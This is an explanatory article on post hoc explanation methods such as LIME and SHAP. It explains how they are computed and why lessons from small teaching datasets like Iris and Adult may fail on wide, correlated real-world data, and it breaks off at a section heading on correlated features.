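# Why explainable-AI tutorials on simple datasets may not carry over to real-world data

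## How explanation methods work and the datasets they are taught on

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that aims to show people why a model produced a particular output. The most accurate models for large datasets tend to be neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, and people can learn almost nothing from their parameters about why a model rejected a particular loan application or flagged a particular scan. Some researchers therefore build models simple enough to read. Most tutorials instead leave the trained model unchanged and use a separate method to explain its output. This is called a post hoc explanation because the method produces it after training.

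Students and engineers learn explanation methods from library documentation, course notebooks and survey articles. Much of that material uses a few public datasets, such as flower measurements, an extract from a 1994 census survey, or images of handwritten digits. With data this simple, a reader can see whether an explanation makes sense. A hospital or an insurer works with hundreds of overlapping columns, gaps in the records, outcomes that may occur once in a thousand cases, and a population that changes from year to year. How well lessons from the simple datasets carry over to such data depends on what the methods compute.

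Tutorials mostly cover feature attribution, which gives each feature (an input variable such as age or a pixel value) a number for its contribution to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known attribution methods. For images, the usual display is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions said to have influenced the prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if you had asked for 8,000 instead of 10,000".

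### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to any single case, even if no straight line could describe it as a whole. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs no access to the model's insides. It only sends inputs and reads outputs, in four steps:

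1. Alter the case. LIME makes some thousands of copies of the case and changes each one at random. In a text it removes words. In an image it greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table it draws new values for the columns.
2. Query the model. The model makes a prediction for every altered copy, and these predictions become the labels of a new, artificial dataset.
3. Weight by closeness. Each copy z receives the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where x is the original case, D is a measure of distance and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. Copies far from the original count for almost nothing.
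4. Fit a line. LIME fits a linear model g that makes the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as possible. Here f is the complex model and z′ is a simplified description of the copy, for example a list of which words are still present. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short, and the coefficients of g are the explanation.

Several of these steps involve a choice that the user may never notice. The width σ determines how close a point must be to count as "near". The method of altering the case matters as much. In *Tutorial H2O continuous and cat*, a LIME notebook for tables, LIME generates each new value in a numerical column by taking a random draw from a normal distribution, multiplying it by the column's standard deviation and adding the column's mean. It draws the value for each column independently of the others.

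Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged two limits of their method. Explanations made of image patches cannot express every reason for a prediction. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. And if the model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no line will fit it well. They proposed measuring how well the line fits the model on the altered copies and showing users that figure with the explanation.

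LIME's basic tutorial for tables shows how well the method suits small data. A random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) sorts iris flowers into three species from four measurements and gets 29 of 30 test flowers right. It gives one flower a probability of 1.0 of being *setosa*, and the tutorial then changes that flower's petal measurements by hand to check their effect. Raising the petal width alone to 1.5 cm cuts the probability to 0.48, raising the petal length alone to 3.5 cm cuts it to 0.55, and raising both cuts it to 0.03. This is easy to predict from a picture of the three species, because *setosa* has the smallest petals.

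### Shapley values and SHAP

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature. They then asked which method of this form has three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the numbers to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to receive zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, the feature's number does not fall.

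Only one set of numbers satisfies all three, and economists had known it since the 1950s as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. For feature i it is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with w(S) = |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!

The sum runs over every subset S of the features other than i. F is the set of all features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The term in brackets is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The weight w(S) makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could be added.

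Suppose a model uses only income and debt to predict the probability that a loan applicant will default. For one applicant, the expected output is 0.20 with neither feature known (the base value), 0.30 with only income known, and 0.45 with only debt known. With both known, the output is the model's prediction, 0.65. Adding income first raises the output from 0.20 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.10. Adding it after debt raises the output from 0.45 to 0.65, a contribution of 0.20. Income's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 0.15. Debt contributes 0.25 when added first and 0.35 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The base value and the two Shapley values add up to the prediction (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.65).

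A reader cannot tell from the final values alone that the two features in this example interact. Separately, they add 0.10 and 0.25, or 0.35 in total, but together they add 0.45. The extra 0.10 exists only because this applicant has both an unfavourable income and an unfavourable debt. The Shapley rule splits it evenly between the features, giving final values of 0.15 and 0.30.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the family of methods that estimate these values for machine learning models. The main difficulty is defining v(S), because most models cannot run with an input missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. In the loan example, that means averaging over the incomes of people with this applicant's level of debt. As a simplification, they allow the user to assume that the features are independent, so the missing incomes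 can come from people with any level of debt. Common SHAP software makes this assumption and draws the missing values from background data, a set of reference cases that the user supplies.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where φᵢ is the feature's SHAP value, wᵢ its coefficient, xᵢ its value in this case and E[xᵢ] its average. The SHAP value is therefore relative to a reference population. If an analyst switches the background data from all applicants to approved applicants only, the same applicant gets different SHAP values even though the model is unchanged.

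LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression in LIME's fourth step yields Shapley values if a particular weighting replaces its distance weights, and they called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. LIME's own weights do not yield Shapley values, so the two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction even when neither has a bug.

The uniqueness result gives SHAP a reputation that goes somewhat beyond what Lundberg and Lee proved. *A Practical Tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2025), published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, recommends SHAP to users who need to be certain that an explanation is valid and reflects what happened inside the model. The theorem guarantees a unique answer only after the user has chosen how to fill in absent features, and it doesn't establish whether that choice suits the data.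 The number of feature subsets also doubles with every added feature, so software usually approximates the answer.

### Three questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, stability and usefulness, none of which is established by a plausible bar chart at the end of a tutorial. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. Stability is how little it changes when something that should not matter, such as the random seed, is changed. Usefulness is whether people do a task better with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

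An explanation can easily have one of these qualities without the others. A method that named income as the main reason for every loan decision, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable but mostly false. A faithful account of a model that weighs 300 features may not help a loan officer who has two minutes to read it. An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more often right, and they will still rate it well in a satisfaction survey.

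Researchers also differ in how they go about testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible tests into three levels:

- Functionally grounded evaluation uses automatic measures and no people. A researcher might count how many features an explanation contains, on the theory that shorter is clearer. The approach is cheap, but somebody must already have shown with people that the measure tracks what matters.
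- Human-grounded evaluation uses people on simplified tasks. Lay volunteers might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, or choose the better of two explanations.
- Application-grounded evaluation uses experts on the real task, or on a shortened version of it. If the system is meant for diagnosis, doctors diagnose with it, and the experimenter counts the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

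"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) says that most evaluation in the field rested to a large extent on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". It accepts that an explanation has passed a first test if it looks reasonable to people. Tutorials mostly go no further than this test, which cannot rank two methods and gives little guidance on whether a result will carry over to another application.

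The original LIME experiments reached the first two levels. To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and his colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew which features the explanations should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. To check usefulness, they showed lay people two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "Atheism", both trained on posts to online discussion groups from the 20 Newsgroups collection. The first classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection, but it relied heavily on incidental formatting. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. The second classifier, trained after many such words were removed, scored lower on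 the posts (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most participants who saw the explanations picked the second classifier as the better one, although held-out accuracy alone would have favored the first.

That is good evidence of usefulness at the human-grounded level, but not of usefulness to doctors or credit analysts at work. The participants could tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion without any training in machine learning. The evidence on LIME's stability is more contested. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies far from the original carry little weight. Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concluded that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

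### What the tutorials run on

Users of SHAP often start with its documentation, where *Tabular examples* covers Iris, census income, diabetes and California house prices. The census dataset is usually called Adult, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult is also common in other tutorials and libraries. LIME's tutorial for tables uses it along with Iris and a mushroom dataset. The library shapiq includes it with bike rentals and California housing, and Seldon's *alibi.datasets package*, part of the explanation library Alibi, offers it with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. xai-teacher's *datasets api* includes both Adult and COMPAS, a set of criminal records discussed below. In *Lab3b Local explanation methods SHAP sol* (2026), from a course at Politecnico di Torino, students load Adult with one line of code, train a random forest and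 explain its predictions.

Other courses use different datasets, though rarely larger ones. Students at the Hertie School (2025) in Berlin trained a small neural network on German Credit and applied LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual method to invented applicants. In *Palmer Penguins*, Pandey and Peischl predict the sex of penguins from their body measurements. The website XAI Tutorials covers random forests, image networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models), and its *Tutorials for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) methods* lists practice on "real-world examples" among its aims. The Shapley exercise in the site's *Introduction to SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP)* has four houses and three features.

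The figures below describe the standard public versions. Teaching copies often drop columns or rows.

| Dataset and task | Rows | Features | Data from | Missing values | Class balance | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: species of flower | 150 | 4 | 1930s | None | 50 of each species | SHAP, LIME's tutorial |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 48,842 (32,561 in SHAP's copy) | 14 (12 in SHAP's copy) | 1994 | In about 7% of rows | 24% above | Politecnico di Torino, shapiq, Seldon |
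| German Credit: good or bad loan | 1,000 | 20 | 1973–75 | None marked | 70% good, 30% bad | Hertie School |
| COMPAS: new offence within two years | 7,214 | 53 columns, of which users pick a handful | 2013–14 | In some columns | 45% yes, as labelled | Bennetot and colleagues, xai-teacher |
| MNIST: handwritten digit | 70,000 | 784 pixels | 1990s | None | About 10% per digit | LIME's tutorial on digits |
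| Palmer Penguins: sex of bird | 344 | 6 in the course example | 2007–09 | In 11 rows | 165 female, 168 male after removal of the 11 | Pandey and Peischl |
| Mushroom: edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 22 | 1981 field guide | In one column | 52% edible | LIME's tutorial |
| California housing: median price by district | 20,640 | 8 | 1990 | None | Not applicable (the target is a price) | SHAP, shapiq |

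Age and size are not the only peculiarities. Researchers have documented outright faults in three of these datasets, all of them about people.

The problem with the Adult dataset is its target, which is whether a person earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues pointed out in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that this was a high threshold in 1994, at about the 76th percentile of individual incomes in the United States and about the 89th among women. Very few women in the data earned more than that. A model trained on this label learns something about the cut-off as well as about earnings, and conclusions about its fairness change when the cut-off changes. An attribution that gives "sex" a large value also depends on this arbitrary cut-off.

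German Credit has a more basic defect because the code table that circulated with it for decades was partly wrong. Ulrike Grömping traced the data to their origin in *South German Credit Data* (2019) and found that several columns did not mean what the documentation claimed. The labels for the foreign-worker column were reversed. The column for sex and marital status put single men and non-single women under one code, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. The sample also contains a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank actually had. A SHAP chart based on the old version can be faithful to the model and still describe the applicant wrongly. Measures of faithfulness will not catch this error because it is in how the columns are documented.

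COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The dataset of that name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and published its analysis in 2016. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. It therefore kept reoffenders it should have excluded, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to about 45%. The base value of any SHAP explanation built on the dataset changes with that rate.

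These faults went unnoticed for years in datasets that thousands of people had used, perhaps because people treat a teaching dataset as a placeholder. A student who wants to see what a SHAP plot looks like has no reason to ask what "foreign worker" meant to a German bank in 1974.

### What a tidy demonstration takes for granted

The demonstrations also rely on conditions that usually go unstated. One is that the features are few and have names a person understands. With four flower measurements, or even the twelve columns in SHAP's version of the Adult dataset, a chart can show every feature. Ribeiro and his colleagues wrote that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to comprehend it, even if every weight is displayed.

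A second assumption is that features vary more or less independently, but the teaching data do not meet it. In Iris, petal length and petal width have a correlation of 0.96. When LIME's tutorial raises one and leaves the other unchanged, it tests the random forest on a combination of measurements that does not occur in real flowers. Adult's published columns include education twice, once as a category and once as a number. The demonstration still works because the conclusion (small petals mean *setosa*, schooling goes with income) is the same whichever column the method attributes the prediction to.

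Tutorials often begin by removing incomplete records. Pandey and Peischl drop the penguins with missing entries before fitting any model, which leaves 333 birds split almost evenly between the sexes. This does little harm when it removes only 11 of 344 penguins. Removing every patient with a missing laboratory value from a hospital's data might leave no patients at all, and any who remained would be unusual.

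The population also stays the same. The Turin lab follows standard practice and sets aside a random fifth of Adult for testing, so the test cases come from the same survey as the training cases. The exercise therefore cannot show how an explanation behaves when next year's applicants differ from last year's. The newsgroup experiment shows how such a test can mislead, since the weaker classifier looked better until Ribeiro and colleagues tested both classifiers on documents from another source.

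Most lessons also use only one modality, or type of input. Bennetot and colleagues organise their tutorial by data type, treating tables, images, text and graphs separately. They say that some of the methods would also work on mixed data, but give no example. Organising by data type makes sense for teaching, but no single section covers the case of a clinician who reads a scan together with the referral letter and the blood results.

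The most important condition for the learner is that the answer is already known. In an experiment that relied on this condition, Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, which is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

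The result is real and often retold, but it depends on the students knowing what a wolf is. The explanation highlighted a region, and the students used their own knowledge to recognize that it was the wrong one. If a model instead predicts kidney failure, and the explanation highlights a moderately raised phosphate level in a patient on three drugs, a nephrologist may have a view, but she cannot tell at a glance whether the model has picked up on physiology or on a quirk in which patients her hospital tests.

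Tutorials can move from data that readers can judge for themselves to data that they can't, without pointing out the difference. Bennetot and colleagues apply SHAP to loan defaults and to bipolar disorder, and describe the results as "intuitive" both times. Readers can agree about the loans, where people who are late with the first payment default more often. But few readers have any intuition about the bipolar disorder result, in which high variation in a patient's recorded movement lowers the predicted probability of the diagnosis. The counterfactual example is even harder to judge. A patient in his or her late forties has a predicted probability of 0.28 for bipolar II disorder. Moving the age to the late sixties and lowering a depression score from 25 to 20.5 raises the probability to 0.52. Only a psychiatrist could say whether this change is meaningful, and perhaps not even a psychiatrist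 could tell from two numbers. Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that methods such as SHAP explain the model's inner functioning without comparing it with an expert's reading.

### Why teachers use simple data anyway

Simple datasets are still useful for practice. They load in one line of code and run on any laptop, and speed matters in a classroom. When LIME was new, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Anyone may copy the data, so students in different places can compare results. Institutions rarely share patient records or loan files, and a tutorial that nobody else can rerun teaches less. HSMA's *Exercise Solution*, from an English programme that trains health-service staff in data science, introduces the penguins dataset as "a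 great dataset for practising classification problems".

Small datasets are most useful for teaching how explanation methods calculate their results. The four-house exercise at XAI Tutorials asks the student to compute Shapley values by hand from the model's output for every combination of three features. The average prediction is 22.5 (in thousands of dollars) and the prediction for the first house is 24.2, so the three values must add up to 1.7. The published solution gives 2.5, 1.23 and −2.13, which add up to 1.6. Part of the gap comes from rounding the first value down from 2.53, and the rest comes from an error in the third value, whose four terms sum to −2.07. Correcting both brings the total to 1.7. A student can find the error by hand because the example is so small. In a model with 300 features, where software approximates the Shapley values, the same discrepancy would look like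 sampling error.

A teacher can also plant a fault in simple data and see whether a method finds it, as with the photographs of wolves. Synthetic data extends this approach because the correct answers are known. Doshi-Velez and Kim also consider tests without human participants reasonable for a method that is not yet mature. But it is a mistake to treat success on such data as evidence of how a method will perform in deployment.

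Some developers distinguish simple tutorial examples from more complex ones. The explanation library DIANNA labels one group of its tutorials "Illustrative (Simple)" and offers others on research data, including a random forest that emulates a physical model of heat exchange between land and atmosphere. SHAP provides a national health survey and an artificial dataset with 60 features in correlated groups, as well as Iris and Adult.

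There is also no sharp line between toy data and real data. Adult contains real survey answers from American households, and roughly one row in fourteen has a missing value. LIME's tutorial treats the question marks that mark these gaps as another category, so "unknown" becomes an occupation like any other. At the difficult end of the range, Bennetot and colleagues include company accounts in which about 99% of firms do not default in the following year. They balance the classes by generating artificial defaulters before they train the model. In their loan example, they warn that SHAP shows which variables influenced the output most but not how the size of each one affects it, and they blame the imbalance, the volume of missing data and the small number of features. Iris, Adult and the loan data therefore lie on a scale of difficulty, and the point at which a method begins to fail can differ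 for each kind of difficulty.

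## Many features and many rows

Iris and a bank's loan records differ most obviously in width, the number of features. Width matters because the Shapley formula uses the value v(S) for every subset S of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Iris has four features and therefore 16 subsets. SHAP's copy of Adult has twelve features and 4,096 subsets. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and exact calculation is generally infeasible for more than twenty features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods.

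Even Adult exceeds this limit once an engineer prepares it for a typical model. Many models can't take a word such as "divorced" as input, so one-hot encoding replaces each category column with a yes-or-no column for every category. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on a version of Adult in which this encoding turned 12 columns into 106. Those 106 columns have about 8 × 10³¹ subsets, and a computer evaluating a million per second would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ years to get through them all.

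### Estimating from a sample of subsets

Software therefore evaluates a sample of the subsets and estimates the rest of the sum. Kernel SHAP does this with a regression:

1. Draw a subset S at random, with probability proportional to (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size.
2. Keep the case's own values for the features in S, fill in the others from the background data, and average the model's outputs. The average is v(S).
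3. Repeat for n subsets, and write each one as a row of ones (present) and zeros (absent).
4. Fit a linear model to the rows by least squares, under the constraint that the coefficients add up to the prediction minus the base value. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

If the regression used every subset with these weights, it would return the exact Shapley values. The weights are largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 100 features, each subset containing one feature has a weight of 0.01, and each subset containing 50 has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

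The sampling error comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if a model only added up a separate contribution from each feature, any sample of subsets varied enough to determine the coefficients would give the exact answer. In most models, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present, and the sample covers only some of those combinations, so a second run with different subsets gives different estimates.

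Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured KernelSHAP's error by explaining one census-income prediction 250 times. Nearly all the error was variance, meaning scatter between runs, rather than bias. The variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of subsets sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many subsets. They proved this rate for a modified version of the method and observed it for the original.

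They also improved the method by evaluating every sampled subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out. On four datasets, this pairing reached the same accuracy with 2.5 to 14 times fewer samples, about nine times fewer on average. Pairing works because Shapley values depend only on half the difference between v(S) and the value of its complement. In the loan example, where v was 0.20 with nothing known, 0.30 with income, 0.45 with debt and 0.65 with both, the two half-differences are (0.65 − 0.20)/2 = 0.225 and (0.30 − 0.45)/2 = −0.075. Their sum is income's Shapley value, 0.15.

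*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) compares estimates with exact values on eight datasets from the SHAP library. The table shows results for six of them, with a budget of ten evaluations of v per feature. The error is the squared length of the difference between the estimated and true lists of values, divided by the squared length of the true list, so an error of 0.01 means the estimate is off by about 10%. The Kernel SHAP column refers to the SHAP library's version, which already uses pairing.

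| Dataset | Features | Possible subsets | Evaluations | Mean error, Kernel SHAP | Mean error, Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 16 | All 16 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| California housing | 8 | 256 | 80 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 12 | 4,096 | 120 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Artificial, independent features | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 600 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| Artificial, correlated groups | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 600 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
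| Communities (statistics on US communities) | 101 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1,010 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

A user who learns Kernel SHAP on Iris sees no sampling error, because the software evaluates every subset of features. On Communities the estimate is off by about 15%, which is modest given that the sample covers almost none of the possible subsets. The number of features is only one cause of the error, since the artificial data with 60 independent features produced half the error of Adult, which has 12. Musco and Witter found that the error is larger when a plain sum of contributions fits the model poorly.

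Their own method, Leverage SHAP, picks a subset size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a subset of that size. They proved that the number of evaluations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. By their formula, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies the evaluations by between 100 and 300. The guarantee covers how well the regression fits, but the accuracy of the individual values still depends on the interactions in the model.

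Measured errors for thousands of features are harder to find. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest methods, and its error tables cover at most 111 features. The method chooses subsets as it goes, by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and then evaluating the pair of subsets that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An earlier method of this kind could take hours or days, and ShapleyOG matches its accuracy with up to 1,634 times less overhead. On average, ShapleyOG beats the fixed sampling schemes when one evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough.

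A few thousand evaluations would not be enough for gene data, for example. The breast cancer dataset that Covert and Lee used has 17,814 genes, of which they analysed a random 100 to avoid overfitting. A regression with 17,814 unknown coefficients needs roughly that many different subsets for a unique solution. With fewer, the software has to add an assumption, such as that most coefficients are zero. Patel switched off a default setting in the SHAP library that selects features in this way and can return exact zeros. When this setting is on, a zero in the chart may mean the software dropped the feature from the regression, even though the model uses it.

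### Exact values for trees, and models that predict explanations

Decision trees avoid most of this problem. The models in Musco and Witter's experiments consisted of 100 trees, each at most four questions deep, so at most four features can affect whether a case reaches a given leaf (an end point that holds a number). Four features have only 16 subsets, and every other feature's Shapley value for that leaf is zero, however many columns the table has. When a model's output is a sum, its Shapley values are the sums of the parts' Shapley values, so software can calculate them for each leaf and add them up. Tree SHAP uses this structure to compute exact values quickly, which is how Musco and Witter knew the correct values for 101 features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) extends the idea to any model output that is a product of one term per feature, as a leaf's is, and computes the values to a tolerance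 that the user sets.

Tree SHAP's values are exact for the score that the trees add up to. In a boosted classifier, that score is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the values do not convert directly into percentage points of risk. Tree SHAP can handle an absent feature either by averaging over background rows or by using the proportions of training cases that went down each branch. These two options can give different values for the same prediction, and the choice matters more when features are correlated. Tree SHAP does not work for neural networks.

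For other models, a team can train a second model to predict the attributions, which is called amortized estimation. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced a version of it because Kernel SHAP was too slow for some uses of large models with many inputs. Training doesn't require the true Shapley values. The second model predicts attributions for a training case, and the software compares their sum over a random subset of features S with the change from the base value to v(S). It then adjusts the second model to shrink the gap, using the same weights as Kernel SHAP. After training, each new explanation takes a single pass through the second model.

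Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, used amortized estimators because fraud-detection systems need explanations within milliseconds. They trained one for each of eight variants of the Shapley value and compared the results with Kernel SHAP runs that used many samples. The variant that replaces absent features with zero matched Kernel SHAP most closely. Averaged over datasets and models, its top feature was the same in 90% of cases, and its top five shared 91% of their features with Kernel SHAP's. Rerunning the estimator will not expose its errors, because it returns the same numbers every time.

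### The cost of a million cases

Kernel SHAP repeats its full computation for each case, so the total time grows with the number of rows. Patel used 1,500 subsets and 40 background rows, or 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. At that rate, explaining a million cases would take about 29 days on one process, or about one day if split across 29 processes. Patel explained only 120 of Adult's 16,281 test cases. Explaining all of them under the study's nine conditions, with three repeats, would have taken nearly 13 days.

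Those 2.5 seconds were for 12 features and a forest that Patel had configured for speed. With 1,000 features and ten subsets per feature, the same calculation gives about 17 seconds per case, or 193 days for a million cases, even if the model runs no slower with more features.

Teams can save time by explaining only the cases that a person will review. They can also shrink the background sample, since halving the background rows halves the number of model evaluations. But every v(S) is an average over those rows, so a small sample makes it less precise. Suppose a model's predictions across the population have a standard deviation of 0.30. The base value calculated from 40 random rows then has a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.009 for 1,000 rows. A true base value of 0.24 could easily come out as 0.20 or 0.29, and the attributions would shift to make up the difference.

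Small samples also miss rare groups. If 1% of applicants are self-employed farmers, a random sample of 40 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Every explanation then compares its case with a population that has no farmers. All million explanations share this error, so averaging them doesn't remove it, and a new random seed won't reveal it unless the seed also changes the background rows.

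Patel avoided replacing the background with a few averaged rows because the average of two category codes may not match any category. In that case, the encoding step produces a row for a person with no occupation.

The usual arithmetic check does not detect any of this. In the four-house exercise, a student could find a mistake by noticing that the values didn't add up to the right total. Kernel SHAP forces its values to add up correctly, whether or not another run would divide the total in the same way. In all 3,240 of Patel's explanations, the values matched the total to within rounding error.

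### LIME in wide tables

LIME doesn't sum over subsets, but it relies on the distance between the original case and altered copies of it, and this distance becomes less informative as columns are added. Each column contributes its own random difference. With many columns, these differences average out, and nearly all the copies end up at about the same distance from the original.

This example uses an exactly average case in a table of independent, standardised columns, with the kernel width σ set to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. It compares two copies of the case, one nearer to it than 97.5% of the copies and one farther away than 97.5%. With 4 columns, LIME's formula gives them weights of 0.81 and 0.007, so the near copy counts 114 times as much. With 100 columns, the weights are 0.27 and 0.10. With 1,000 columns, they are 0.20 and 0.14, so LIME is fitting one line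 to the whole population and the explanation is no longer local in any useful sense.

Keeping σ small, at the 1.5 used for 4 columns, does not solve the problem, because at 100 columns the near copy outweighs the far one by almost 50 billion to one. The fit then depends on the few closest copies out of thousands, and the next run will draw different ones. The user has to choose a σ between these extremes, and tutorials on 4 or 12 columns give little practice at that.

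*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in a credit model with 100 variables. LIME weights its copies using all the columns and only then picks the few features to show. On this model, it gave many small coefficients of nearly equal size and failed to separate the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones. To fix this, the researchers chose 20 variables and trained the model on those alone, which isn't an option for a team that has to explain a model already in use.

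They then ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the 20-variable model had correctly classed as a good payer. The runs agreed when the kernel width and the penalty that keeps coefficients small were well chosen, but with poorly chosen settings, each run produced a different line for the same person. The researchers proposed two scores for detecting this, one for how many selected features two runs have in common and one for how often the confidence intervals of their coefficients overlap.

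Patel measured the disagreement for 120 people in Adult. Two LIME runs on the same person had a median rank correlation of 0.944, where 1 means that all 12 features come out in the same order. Swapping the third feature with the fifth and the eighth with the tenth, for example, gives a correlation of 0.944. The median for Kernel SHAP was 0.997. With either method, the top three features were usually the same from run to run. The comparison favours Kernel SHAP because it made 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, while LIME made 5,000.

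Faithfulness was the bigger problem for LIME in this experiment. Its linear fit accounted for a median of only 54.5% of the variation in the model's outputs on the weighted copies, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations. The dataset had 12 features, fewer than bank or hospital datasets typically have.

### Reading six features out of thousands

When a model has thousands of features, software usually shows only the largest few attributions and combines or omits the rest. Suppose a model with 2,000 features predicts a risk of 0.44 for a patient, compared with a base value of 0.20. The six largest attributions are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.19. Of the other 1,994 features, 1,047 raise the risk by 0.0005 each and 947 lower it by 0.0005 each, for a net increase of 0.05.

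A chart of this prediction would show six bars and perhaps a seventh labelled "1,994 other features: +0.05". The six features appear to account for 79% of the difference (0.19 of 0.24). But the absolute values of the other 1,994 attributions add up to 0.997, so the six features make up only 16% of the total absolute attribution. If the chart omits the seventh bar, readers cannot estimate what is missing.

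Sampling error makes the small attributions even less informative. Covert and Lee suggest stopping Kernel SHAP when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest values. In this example, 1% of the gap is about 0.0005, as large as each of the 1,994 small attributions. The estimates could therefore meet this threshold without showing whether any one of those features raises or lowers the risk.

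The common remedy is to group features and treat each group as a single feature that is either present or absent. Patel did this by explaining Adult's 12 original columns and treating the one-hot encoding as part of the model. The number of subsets fell from 8 × 10³¹ to 4,096. Occupation received one attribution instead of 15, and LIME could no longer generate people with two occupations or none. A hospital could group its columns by organ system or by the test that produced them.

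Grouping hides whatever happens inside a group. If one kidney measurement raises a patient's risk by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.10, a group called "kidney function" may get zero. The choice of groups can also change the attributions, even when the model and the patient stay the same. Suppose a model adds 0.12 to the risk only when creatinine, urea and blood pressure are all abnormal. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.04, so the two kidney measurements, creatinine and urea, total 0.08. If the analyst groups those two, they count as a single feature, and the group and blood pressure each get 0.06. An analyst can avoid this by calculating every attribution separately and then adding them up within each group, but that requires the full calculation that grouping was meant to avoid.

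## Correlated features

Creatinine and urea, the two kidney measurements in the last example, usually rise together because failing kidneys clear both of them poorly. Real-world datasets contain many pairs like this, such as a bank customer's average and highest balances, or an employee's age and years of service. These correlations often do little harm to a model's predictions, but they cause more trouble for explanations, because LIME and SHAP change some features while holding others fixed, and correlated features seldom change separately in real life.

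### Inputs that cannot occur

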